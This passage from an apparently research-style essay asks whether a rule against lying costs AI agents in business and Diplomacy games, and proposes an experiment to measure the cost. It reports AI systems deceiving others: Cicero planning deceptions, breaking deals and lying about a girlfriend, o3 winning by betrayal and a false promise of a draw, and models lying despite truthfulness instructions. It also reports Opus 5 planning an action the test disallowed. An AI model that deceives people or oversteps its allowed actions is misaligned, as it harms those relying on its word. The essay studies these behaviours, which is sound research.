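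Suspicion can also lower a model's earnings. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. The model placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts and came twelfth. Comparing its balance with a more trusting model's would measure this caution along with any difference in honesty. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that a simulation doesn't prove a model would behave the same way in a live business.

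### Diplomacy

Broken promises matter more in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each control a country on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, as *Should I Trust You?* (2025) explains. A player wins by capturing 18 of the 34 supply centres. The countries start out fairly equal, so players need allies to get ahead. But only one player can win, and one betrayal at the right moment can decide the game.

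In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, János Kramár and colleagues (2022) studied artificial players that could agree on joint moves. Players that made agreements did better than players that couldn't communicate, but similar players that broke their agreements beat the honest ones. The payoff gap here is what honest players lost by following the rule to keep agreements when their rivals didn't.

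The researchers then changed how the honest players reacted to being cheated. Some stopped making agreements with the cheat, while others went further and played to hurt the cheat. The willingness to punish greatly reduced the advantage of breaking agreements, without any honest player having to break one first. Punishment is less useful near the end of a game, when a cheat has little left to lose.

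In the same year, Meta presented Cicero, an AI that played Diplomacy against people in ordinary language. Meta said it had trained Cicero to be largely honest and that it would never intentionally attack an ally. *AI Deception* (2023) examined the transcripts and found that Cicero planned deceptions, broke deals and, when a human player asked where it had been, answered with a lie about a girlfriend. Cicero's results therefore can't count as those of an honest player.

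*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that Cicero consistently beat human players, mainly through good moves, but was weak at deceiving and persuading them. Its wins therefore don't show that deception wins games. A player with such a large tactical advantage might win honestly, though nobody has tested an honest version of Cicero.

In 2025, Alex Duffy of the media company Every had language models play Diplomacy against each other. OpenAI's o3 won most of the games, often by deceiving its opponents, while Claude Opus 4 reportedly would not lie. In one game, o3 promised Opus a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow, and betrayed Opus after it had abandoned an ally.

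Opus 4 lost that game because it believed a lie, not because it refused to tell one. Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake when it paid fraudulent wholesalers. A side constraint against lying doesn't require an agent to trust everyone, so an honest player that checked what others told it would avoid these losses. If training a model to be honest also tends to make it trusting, though, honesty and trust will be hard to separate in practice.

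### The missing experiment

A direct measurement would compare the same model with and without the rule, against the same rule-breaking rivals, in a contest long enough for small differences to compound. Of these experiments, only Kramár's Diplomacy games with deviators include both that comparison and those rivals, but a game of Diplomacy ends once somebody wins, which limits how long differences can compound.

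The rule would have to bind the model without changing its other abilities. An instruction may not be enough, since El and Zou's models deceived people despite being told to stay truthful. Further training might make a model honest but also more timid or more trusting. Researchers could instead check each message before it is sent, block any that contains a deliberate lie, and let the model write a replacement. They could also give a comparison group an irrelevant rule, such as never selling anything in a green wrapper, to see how much of the loss comes simply from having messages blocked.

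The constrained copy would also need time to practise, because a model that has always negotiated by inventing offers may at first have no other strategy. Both copies should practise against rivals that cheat, like those in the test.

In Vending-Bench 2, each model runs only one machine, so its profits sit in the bank instead of funding growth. Opus 5 planned to install a second machine, which the test did not allow. Letting models buy more machines would show whether early gains from cheating make a business grow faster. *AutoVend* already examines how agents perform at different scales of operation.

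Researchers could then plot the logarithm of the honest model's odds over many simulated years to see whether the loss happens once or compounds. They should hide the simulation's end date from the models, which may otherwise delay betrayals until the last day. Researchers should also vary the number of honest competitors, because honest competitors might help one another or compete for the same honest suppliers.

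Detecting small gaps would take many runs. If a model averages $10,000 a year and its results typically vary by $2,500 between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a 10% gap requires about 100 runs with the rule and 100 without. Those runs would cost about $21,000 at GPT-6 Sol's price, not counting the rivals' fees. Detecting a 1% gap would take about 10,000 runs of each kind and cost about $2 million, unless the researchers reduced the variation by giving both copies of the model the same customers, weather and suppliers.
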